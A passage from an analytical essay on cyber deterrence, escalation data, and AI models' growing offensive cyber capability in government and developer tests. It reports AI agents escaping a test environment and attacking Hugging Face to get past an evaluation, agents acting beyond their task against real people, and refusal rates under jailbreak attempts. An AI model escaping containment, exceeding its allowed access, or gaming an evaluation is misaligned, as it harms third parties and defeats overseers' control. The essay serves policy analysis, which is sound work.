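The compilers later extended the data to 2020. The Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* gives 433 incidents, while *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID)* (Maness, Valeriano and colleagues, 2023) gives 429. Espionage makes up 61 per cent, disruption 28 per cent and degradation about 11 per cent. No incident scores above 6. The share that won a concession from the victim fell from 4.5 per cent in the earlier version to 2.8 per cent. That is about 12 incidents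 in both versions, so the more than 160 added incidents include almost no new concessions. In the Cato paper's count, every attacker that won a concession had also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats.

A newer study appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) examined 54 well-documented campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labelled 33 of them escalatory. Their rule is based on a campaign's operational impact, links to a state, connection to a crisis and duration. Two independent coders agreed almost perfectly on the labels, so the rule is clear. But it doesn't include whether the victim hit back harder, so a campaign can count as escalatory even if it provoked no response. By its own account, the study finds more escalation than earlier work because it includes escalation well below armed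 conflict.

Counts of cyber incidents also depend on what the compilers leave out. Valeriano, Maness and Jensen exclude incidents caused by criminals. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by the University of Heidelberg, includes them and lists 3,416 incidents for 2000 to 2024. Fewer operations also need not mean less harm. According to Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, in *Cyber Activity Balance 2025*, EuRepoC recorded 211 operations against targets in the European Union in 2024 and 179 in 2025, but the number of targets rose from 357 to 388.

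### Why so few attacks lead to war

The British think tank RUSI observes that no state has yet answered a cyberattack with conventional force. Israel's 2019 air strike on a building it said Hamas hackers were using is arguably an exception, although the two sides were already exchanging fire and Hamas is not a state.

Lonergan and Lonergan (2023), in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, explain the pattern mostly by the features of cyber operations. They are secret, so a government can ignore one without the public seeing it back down. They usually do limited damage, which gives the victim less to avenge. They also produce intelligence, and a state that uses its access to cause damage will probably lose that access. Lonergan and Lonergan add that a leader who wants to escalate with a cyberattack may have nothing suitable ready, because serious attacks need time, access and the right technical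 conditions, which rarely come together at the moment of decision. Lonergan (2022) wrote in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that nobody should have been surprised that cyberattacks seemed to play little part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine that year.

This explains ordinary cyber conflict well, but it is less reassuring about sabotage under MAIM. If the stakes are as high as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the damage would not be limited. The saboteur would also have had years to prepare access to a few known data centres, so it might well be ready when the crisis came.

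Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, object that the reassuring cases come mainly from calmer times. They argue that whether cyber capabilities are escalatory depends on the situation, and they describe four mechanisms.

In relatively calm periods, a cyber operation can relieve pressure between states. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, for example, traffic-flooding attacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much better than a missile strike. But a cyberattack can also start a crisis, and once war looks likely, states have less reason to hold back their most powerful cyber weapons. In an "escalation inversion", a capability that used to relieve pressure now pushes states towards war. Hidden access to a rival's network works best as a surprise and may vanish if the rival finds it, so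 a government that expects to fight anyway has reason to use it early. Players in Schneider and colleagues' wargame behaved in much this way when the stakes were high.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran provides a partial test. American-led military operations began on 28 February. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026) records 45 operations against the United States in the first quarter and no measurable departure from the long-term average. *Cyber Conflict Briefing Q2 2026* (Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues, 2026) records 51 in the second quarter, with more attacks on American critical infrastructure. Iran was the most frequent suspected state attacker for the first time, with 13 incidents. Yet the worldwide total fell from 187 to 162, 9 per cent below the long-term average.

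Cyber threats can be hard to judge, even in wartime. In June, Handala, a hacking group that analysts link to the Iranian government, broke into a Californian water company and published customers' data. It claimed that it could also cut off the water but had decided not to for now. Experts found no evidence that it had reached the systems that control the supply, although the group had paralysed other victims' networks before.

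The war neither confirms nor refutes Healey and Jervis's argument. Cyberattacks did not start it, and once the bombing began, Iran had little further escalation to avoid. Their worst case is a crisis between two great powers that are not yet fighting but each have hidden access to something vital. No such crisis has happened. *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) still describes the question of cyber escalation as one of the most debated in the field.

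### Whether threats prevent attacks

Deterrence could explain why no incident has scored above 6 on the severity scale. Scores from 7 to 10 imply sustained national damage and deaths, and Healey and Jervis argue in an Atlantic Council version of their article that governments recognise tacit limits beyond which the victim would go to war. But the data would look the same without any threat if Lonergan and Lonergan are right that severe attacks are difficult to arrange, or if states have had little reason to attempt one.

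Milder attacks are so common that threats against them have clearly not worked very well. EuRepoC's *Cyber Deterrence is Overrated* blames the difficulty of attributing attacks, demonstrating and controlling digital weapons, and making threats to use them credible. In the second quarter of 2026, only about 56 per cent of recorded incidents had been attributed to anyone, including cases in which the attackers claimed responsibility. If governments punished half of the operations they could attribute, the chance of punishment, *p*, would be 0.28. The penalty would then have to be more than 3.6 times the gain to deter an attacker, even if nobody ever punished the innocent.

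A worse attack also doesn't reliably bring a stronger response. EuRepoC's review of 2024 found that the rate of political responses did not rise steadily with an operation's intensity. Sanctions often fall on people well below those who give the orders. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Union sanctioned nine individuals and four entities over operations by Turla, a hacking group directed by Russia's security service. Such sanctions may inconvenience the hackers, but they do very little harm to the Russian state. Bendiek and Jonas Hemmelskamp argued in 2025 that deterrence alone was failing to change attackers' behaviour and that resilience mattered most.

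### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in September 2015 is the best candidate for a cyber norm that worked because of a threat. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly help others do so, to give its own companies a commercial advantage. The deal did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

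Washington had been increasing the pressure for more than a year. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the assets of foreign hackers and of companies that profited from their hacking. By that summer officials were telling reporters that they had sanctions ready for Chinese firms. Imposing them would have spoiled Xi's state visit. China sent a senior official to Washington shortly before the visit, and the two sides reached a deal. According to the Cato paper, the American response to Chinese hacking also included covert retaliation.

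In Schelling's terms this was compellence, and it had several features that make compellence more likely to work. The demand was narrow, the visit set a deadline, and China could expect to avoid the sanctions if it agreed. China also gave up only one of its purposes for hacking.

The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that the Chinese groups it tracked were breaking into far fewer companies, both in the United States and in other countries. But it found that the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. That timing fits the indictments better than the threat of sanctions. It also fits two explanations that have little to do with American pressure. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal for private clients on the side. Some of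 the decline may not have been real, since groups that attack fewer targets with more skill are harder to detect.

The restraint did not last. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to Chinese state security, with stealing from companies in many countries. By then the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over the theft of technology. The assurance may have failed because China was being punished economically anyway and no longer gained much by complying. It is equally possible that China's leaders had only ever wanted a pause. In 2026 Zettl-Schabath and colleagues still describe stealing valuable information from governments and private companies as a well-known Chinese pattern.

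The threat probably helped to produce the 2015 agreement, and may have contributed to a year or two of better behaviour. The agreement depended heavily on the thief's purpose, which matters for anyone hoping to copy it for AI. Stealing a company's trained model for a Chinese competitor would break the 2015 rule, but stealing it for Chinese military intelligence would not, even though the break-in would look identical to the victim.

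### Stuxnet and Iran's answer

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it. Stuxnet is the closest precedent for what MAIM's supporters have in mind, since one state used code to damage another's strategic programme without a military strike.

Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast to separate the type of uranium a reactor or bomb needs. Stuxnet infected the industrial controllers that ran them and changed how fast they spun, while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. The machines wore out or broke, and for some time the Iranians seem not to have known why. The attackers wanted to slow the programme and, according to press accounts, to persuade Israel that bombing was unnecessary.

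How much Stuxnet slowed Iran's uranium enrichment is disputed. Craig and Valeriano (2016), in *Conceptualising Cyber Arms Races*, repeat the journalist David Sanger's figure of 984 centrifuges destroyed, about a fifth of those at the plant. Centrifuges of that type also often failed without sabotage. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2013 that the slowdown was temporary and that the case showed the limits of cyber weapons more than their power.

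Even a successful attack might achieve little. If the plant lost a fifth of its output for the six months it took to replace the machines, it would lose 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months of production. To delay the programme by six months, as Delaney's test for MAIM requires, that fifth would have to stay out of action for two and a half years. This estimate leaves out the time engineers spent hunting for a fault and whatever the Iranians lost by distrusting their own equipment. It also assumes that every centrifuge was in use; if some were spares, the loss would be smaller.

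Stuxnet came with no demand, so Iran had nothing to comply with. It worked by denial, and once researchers had published an analysis of the worm, the attackers could not expect the same method to work again.

Iran expanded its cyber forces after the Natanz attack. In March 2012 its Supreme Leader created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. That August, an attack wiped data from about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, which Craig and Valeriano treat as Iranian retaliation. Waves of traffic-flooding attacks also hit American banks. In January 2013 an American general said the Natanz attack had clearly "generated a reaction" and announced plans to add 1,000 cyber staff to his command. According to a leaked US National Security Agency document, Iran had learned from the attacks against it.

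The evidence that Stuxnet caused Iran's cyber build-up is weak, though it is plausible that Iran was reacting to the attack. The published figures for Iran's cyber security budget start in 2013, three years after Stuxnet was discovered, so they can't show whether spending was already rising. The 2015 budget was also only $19.8 million, whereas a statement at a 2012 Congressional hearing put Iran's investment in its cyber capabilities at over $1 billion. The two numbers may cover different things, but a fifty-fold gap suggests that outsiders didn't know the size of the build-up.

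Iran had other motives for expanding its cyber forces. The new council controlled all internet policy, and one of its agencies was to help build a national internet. A government that had faced mass protests in 2009 would have wanted much of this anyway. Sanctions and the threat of an air strike gave it further reasons to look for cheap ways to hurt stronger enemies. Stuxnet probably sped up the expansion and gave it a public justification. It is unclear whether Iran would have had a noticeably smaller cyber force by 2015 without Stuxnet.

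### Measuring a cyber arms race

Craig and Valeriano examined whether such build-ups amount to arms races. They asked whether two rivals were both increasing their capabilities unusually fast, and whether each was responding to the other. Since no one can count secret malware, they used budgets, staff numbers and other rough indicators.

| Indicator | Start | End | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
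| US National Cyber Security Division, budget (2009–14) | $346.5 million | $810 million | 19% |
| US Cyber Command, budget (2010–14) | $124 million | $447 million | 38% |
| Iran, cyber security budget (2013–15) | $3.4 million | $19.8 million | 141% |
| North Korea, estimated hackers (2009–15) | – | twelve times as many | 51% |
| South Korea, secure servers per million people (2003–14) | 14 | 2,178 | 58% |

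Studies of conventional arms races often require growth of at least 8 per cent in each of three consecutive years. The averages in the table are far higher, but Iran's series has only two years of growth, and small new organisations such as Cyber Command, which became fully operational only in 2010, grow quickly in percentage terms whatever their rivals do. Craig and Valeriano therefore compared each cyber budget with the larger budget it belonged to. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security's budget grew by 0.4 per cent while that of its cyber division grew by 69 per cent, and Cyber Command tended to grow while total American defence spending shrank. So governments were making cyber a priority, and a general spending boom does not explain the growth.

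The indicators for Korea are less reliable, but there is better evidence that South Korea reacted to the North. Estimates of the number of North Korean hackers come largely from defectors and South Korean news reports, both of which might exaggerate. The number of secure servers in South Korea also reflects how much people there shop and bank online, because these servers protect internet transactions. South Korea created its cyber command in 2010 after attacks on its government and banks, and its defence ministry gave the North Korean threat as the reason. It called for an increase from 200 to 1,000 specialists in 2012. After another attack in 2013, it announced that it would train 5,000 more. North Korea started ten of the eleven known incidents between the two countries up to 2011.

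Craig and Valeriano conclude that both pairs of states were in arms races, but accept that they cannot show that one side's behaviour caused the other's build-up. American spending in particular may have had more to do with Russia and China than with Iran. Their finding also does not establish that offence breeds offence, because much of what they measured was defence, including the American cyber division and the South Korean servers. A state that reacts to an attack by encrypting its banks' traffic has not made its rival less safe. In Richardson's terms, *k* is positive, but judging how dangerous the reaction is would require separate figures for offensive and defensive spending, which governments seldom publish.

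### When defence looks like preparation for attack

Even a purely defensive programme can alarm a rival if it involves breaking into the rival's networks. Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2017 book of that name. A government trying to stop cyberattacks wants to know which tools its rival is building and whom it plans to attack, and the best place to learn this is inside the rival's systems. It also has to break in early, because access can take months to establish. A state that waits for a crisis will probably have no cyber options when the crisis comes.

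The side that finds the intruder knows none of this, so it may mistake spying for sabotage, as *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* warns.

The incident data suggest that most intruders are spies. Valeriano and his colleagues' dataset has nearly six espionage operations for every one meant to degrade a network, so if those are the only two possibilities, the chance that an intruder is preparing damage is about 15 per cent. A government can tolerate that risk in peacetime but may not in a crisis. Suppose that ignoring a real preparation for attack would do 100 units of harm and reacting to a harmless spy would do 10. Ignoring the intruder then has an expected harm of 0.15 × 100 = 15, against 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 for reacting, so the government reacts even though the intruder is probably a spy.

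### Persistent engagement

Some American strategists think deterrence is the wrong approach to most of this activity. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) set out an alternative, later developed with Emily Goldman, in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*. They argue that states are in constant contact in cyberspace, so there is no period of inactivity for a threat to preserve. Threatening severe punishment for the theft of a weapon design is not credible because no single theft justifies a war, yet a hundred thefts over ten years could shift the balance of power.

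A state should therefore act continually to frustrate its rivals, by finding and exposing their tools and disrupting the computers they operate from. Fischerkeller and Harknett do not expect this to lead to war, because they think states have tacitly settled on an "agreed competition", a range of hostile conduct that all of them treat as short of armed attack. On this view, more activity within that range only makes the competition more intense. They reserve deterrence for attacks above the range, where it seems to have worked or at least not to have failed.

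The United States adopted much of this in 2018. A 2012 order from Barack Obama had required several agencies to review offensive cyber operations carefully. In April 2018 Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, published a vision of "persistent action" against adversaries, and in August Donald Trump gave the military more freedom to launch operations. The Department of Defense's *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary* (2023) says the department has since carried out a significant number of operations under its policy of "defending forward", which means disrupting hostile activity before it reaches the United States.

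The United States continued this approach through 2025 and 2026. A budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 set aside money for offensive cyber operations in the Indo-Pacific. In spring 2026 American authorities shut down the US part of a network of hijacked routers that Russian military intelligence had used to collect passwords. In August they disrupted infrastructure used by hackers linked to China, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026). These two takedowns were among the milder forms the approach can take, because they made an adversary's work harder without damaging anything on its own territory.

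Critics worry about operations on the adversary's own networks. The Cato Institute paper warned soon after the change of policy that China and Russia would see defending forward as pre-emptive attack and come to treat every intrusion, including ordinary spying, as preparation for an attack. The paper favoured better defences, decoys that trap intruders, and limited counterattacks after a rival had struck. A critic in Lawfare doubts that much of an agreed competition exists. This critic argues that Russia, China and the United States want different things and that each regards cyber offence as vital, which produces a security-dilemma spiral rather than a stable balance.

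The evidence does not clearly support either side. The Cato paper's evidence of restraint ends in 2016, before the policy it criticises. EuRepoC's counts peaked in mid-2025 and then fell, which would fit a policy that provoked attacks for seven years about as well as one that eventually suppressed them. The counts also include a great deal of crime. *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (Rottinger, Hemmelskamp and Zettl-Schabath, 2026) puts the average intensity of operations in the last quarter of 2025 at 3.13, slightly above the historical average of 2.94. This small difference is not a sign of either the "forever cyber war" that some critics feared or growing restraint.

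In practice, the United States has not given up deterrence. According to the German think tank DGAP, American doctrine encourages planting malware in an enemy's critical infrastructure so that the threat of activating it deters a major attack. A large AI data centre would be an obvious target for such malware. If the owner found it, he could not tell from the code whether the rival meant to use it only after a violation or at the first good opportunity.

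## Tests of AI systems' offensive cyber capability

Serious cyberattacks have been rare partly because they take skilled people, months of preparation and a way into the target, and a government must have all of this in place when it wants to attack. AI systems now supply some of the skill and shorten the preparation. The best public evidence of how much they help comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before their release.

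### How long a task a model can finish

AISI gives models self-contained hacking problems and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then works out a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its report *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second.

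Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend, partly because its problems had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also capped how much text a model could process per problem, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what newer models can do. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the problems but relied on estimates for the rest.

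The rough pace still looks fairly reliable. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and figures from METR, a research non-profit, imply 4.2 months for software engineering.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

A real attack chains many steps together, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

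| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
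| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence, since two equally good checkpoints would produce a gain at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment that the earlier one could not finish. A model can therefore become more dangerous between product launches, and a rival that watched only for launches would miss the change.

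The December results matter most. The Last Ones contained weaknesses for models to find, whereas AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve could come from a model that succeeds only 78 per cent of the time, but even that would be far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that failed every attempt.

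### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or tried to remove them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. One important Windows protection was also off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, although the models still had no login credentials.

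Alarms alone could greatly reduce the number of successful attacks. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5 per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then stopped the attack, only 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would get through (0.95³² = 0.19). A model might learn to trigger fewer alarms, but ranges without defenders do not reward this.

Other omissions make the simulation harder than real life. Zero Energy had no careless employees and no forgotten old equipment. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise a share of British company networks by themselves, but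 he did not think the result proved that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a good security team. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and the models could perform better with better tools or a human guide.

Attacks on a range also have no consequences for the attacker. A real attacker that trips an alarm may lose months of work, expose its methods and bring retaliation on its government. Deterrence by punishment depends on these consequences, so AISI's results are strong evidence about whether an attack is feasible, but they don't measure whether a government would dare to order one.

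### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Developers also set their own danger levels. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at this level. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

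OpenAI wrote the threshold, tested the model against it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release. AISI's December results give the classification some outside support, but they came three months later. The wording is also unclear about how many systems count as "many". A company can accept that ambiguity in its own policy, but two governments that had agreed to punish each other for crossing such a threshold would need a definition they could both test.

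OpenAI's safeguards have improved but are still incomplete. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected users. These measures would do little to reassure a rival government, which would have to assume that Washington could obtain the unrestricted version.

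### Showing strength without showing the exploit

A state cannot reveal an exploit without losing it, and AI shortens the useful life of even secret exploits. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software and began reporting them to its maintainers. Once the maintainers repair a flaw, no one can use it, including any spy agency that had been saving it for a crisis.

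Suppose a state knows of 20 secret software flaws and software makers repair 5 per cent of them each month. About 15 will still be usable after six months. If AI raises the monthly rate to 30 per cent, only two or three will. A state whose stock shrinks this fast has reason to use it early in a crisis, which is bad for crisis stability, and to keep searching for replacements, which is bad for arms-race stability.

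AI might, however, make it easier to demonstrate the ability to find new exploits. AISI has publicly reported that two models can take over a hardened network, and its report revealed no flaw in any rival's systems. A government known to have such a model could make a credible threat without naming a weakness. But the target could not tell whether the model would work against its own data centres, and it would have reason to be afraid whether or not it had violated any limit. That fear would give it a stronger incentive to arm than to comply.

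Advocates of a build-up already cite test results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks American and Chinese models in a "Cyber Weapon Index" and concludes that the United States must "create and sustain cyber overmatch". Booz Allen, a large government contractor, has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The report also recommends faster defences and deadlines for protecting critical infrastructure, but a Chinese reader would probably pay more attention to the call for "overmatch".

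### Defenders who look like attackers

Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, and a model that can find it can often exploit it too. OpenAI plans to let defenders use Astra's advanced abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic announced its own cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing, alongside Mythos Preview, a model it considered too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

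A foreign intelligence agency that learned of such a programme could not easily tell whether the programme's members were fixing their own networks or studying software that the agency's country also uses. The cybersecurity dilemma usually starts when a defender breaks into a rival's network to learn what attacks to expect, but a defender using these models can alarm a rival without leaving its own network.

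Reporting flaws to the software's maker helps somewhat, because the finder gives up a weapon and a rival that uses the same software gets the fix. But the rival sees only the flaws that the finder reported. A state that found 100 flaws could look generous by reporting 90 and still be dangerous because it kept the ten most useful for attacks.

### Attacks in hours, decisions in days

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. A government can retaliate weeks after an attack and still deter the next one, so such speed does not necessarily undermine the threat of punishment. But it matters a great deal if leaders fear that the attack will destroy their means of responding. They may then give machines or junior officials the authority to strike back, as some teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame did with nuclear weapons, and an automatic counterattack would begin before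 anyone had established who was responsible.

Defenders can automate other measures more safely. A program can cut an infected machine off from the network without identifying who infected it, and if the alarm was false, somebody loses only a few hours' work. After the December tests, the NCSC mostly recommended measures of this kind. It advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, watch continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate and restore their systems.

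### More groups with the same tools

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it in private. In mid-2026 the best open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Open models can also be cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

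AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly below the newest frontier models. But Kimi K3 came out only three months after April, which is too soon to show whether open models will catch up after a lag of four to seven months. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive work. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra to appear during 2027.

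This wider access adds plausible suspects, which weakens deterrence in the model of imperfect attribution. Investigators also identify hackers partly by their tools and habits, which will probably be less distinctive if many groups use the same public AI model.

In November 2026 hackers disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the Prime Minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but the government had not named a culprit. Only a few days had passed, so the lack of a named culprit is not evidence that AI had hidden the attackers' identity. The NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen since September were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers nothing that ordinary criminals lacked.

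### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The argument that AI favours attackers is largely about effort and delay. An attacker needs only one way in and can try thousands of networks, while each defender has to test fixes and install them without breaking anything. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, blames many of the gaps AI has exposed on "years of technical debt" and missing basic protections. Some equipment in the energy industry is so old that it was not designed to connect to the internet.

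Defenders can search their own systems first, with full access to the code and, for now, better models. Early-access programmes are meant to exploit this advantage. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders who can use the closed ones to prepare.

Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Defenders search first and repair the flaws they find. An attacker then searches with an equally good model and needs to find only one that remains. Each side has the same chance of finding each flaw, independently of the other.

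| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker succeeds if defenders repair everything they find | Attacker succeeds if defenders repair 70% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 61% | 98% |
| 99% | 9% | 97% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better models help the attacker at first and then the defender, because few flaws remain. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that growing investment by both sides could favour attack first and defence later. If defenders repair only 70 per cent of the flaws, they never gain that later advantage, however good the models become. The NCSC's finding that attackers mostly exploit old, known weaknesses suggests that many organisations are in the right-hand column. A better model for finding flaws would not help them much unless they also had the staff and money to install the repairs.

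The answer may therefore differ between targets, because a rich AI company with modern equipment could repair nearly everything, while a water company or a hospital could not. If so, AI will gradually make it harder to carry out the sabotage of rival AI projects that MAIM requires, and easier to hurt a rival's public. Threats would then shift from denial towards punishment, with more harm to bystanders and a higher risk of war. AI companies don't yet seem able to repair nearly everything, judging by what happened to two of them in July 2026.

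### An attack that nobody ordered

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No one at OpenAI had told them to do this; they were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. About 700 agents took part, rather than the one or two that people had first assumed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

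Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI too. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own only on 20 July, while following up an internal investigation (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, the company could have sincerely but wrongly denied it.

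In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier asked readers to imagine that the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote. American officials would have had to work out which company's agents were responsible and whether Beijing had ordered the attack. Suppose they were 90 per cent sure of the company and thought three in four such attacks were deliberate. They could be only 67.5 per cent sure (0.9 × 0.75) that retaliation would hit a government that had ordered an attack. Even with good technical attribution, that is below the 75 per cent that the defender demanded in Baliga and colleagues' example. A government that did order an attack would benefit from the same doubt, because it can now plausibly claim that some company's agents escaped.

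Establishing what happened took unusual cooperation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another research group, worked at OpenAI's offices over six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. On 30 July, Hugging Face was still correcting its account of which outside parties had been involved, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. A Chinese laboratory seems very unlikely to admit American investigators on these terms during a crisis, as does an American laboratory to admit Chinese ones. The two governments have since announced an incident channel that could carry a warning or an apology, but only once the agents' owner knew that its agents were responsible.

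A threat of retaliation might have influenced OpenAI, though it could not have deterred the agents. Before the breach, the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that expected a heavy penalty for an escape would have had more reason to investigate those signs. Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under American computer crime law. A court can take months to decide who was careless and set a proportionate penalty, whereas a state that retaliates against another state decides for itself who was at fault.

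A government could announce that it will hold rival governments responsible for anything their companies' agents do, whether or not they ordered it. This would give those governments a strong reason to supervise their laboratories. But it would also mean punishing governments that had kept all their promises, which weakens the assurance that compliance will prevent punishment. Such cases might not be rare. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) mentions several incidents of agents acting beyond their task, including one in which even AISI had to pause its riskiest cyber tests because its own agents had acted against real people.

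Better training may make AI systems less likely to launch attacks that nobody ordered. In a simulation that OpenAI based on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after learning what had gone wrong in that breach, so the result may not apply to escapes that happen differently.

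## What states have done about AI since 2025

Governments have threatened each other much more openly over AI chips and the minerals used in electronics than over AI itself. The United States and China have also started to talk about AI accidents. Little of this looks like deterrence of dangerous AI development, and several of the episodes that come closest had nothing to do with safety.

### Chips and rare earths

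The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. American officials wanted to slow China's military and AI development regardless of how China used the chips, so the controls were a form of denial. They included no promise to lift the restrictions if China's behaviour improved.

China has responded mainly by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply.

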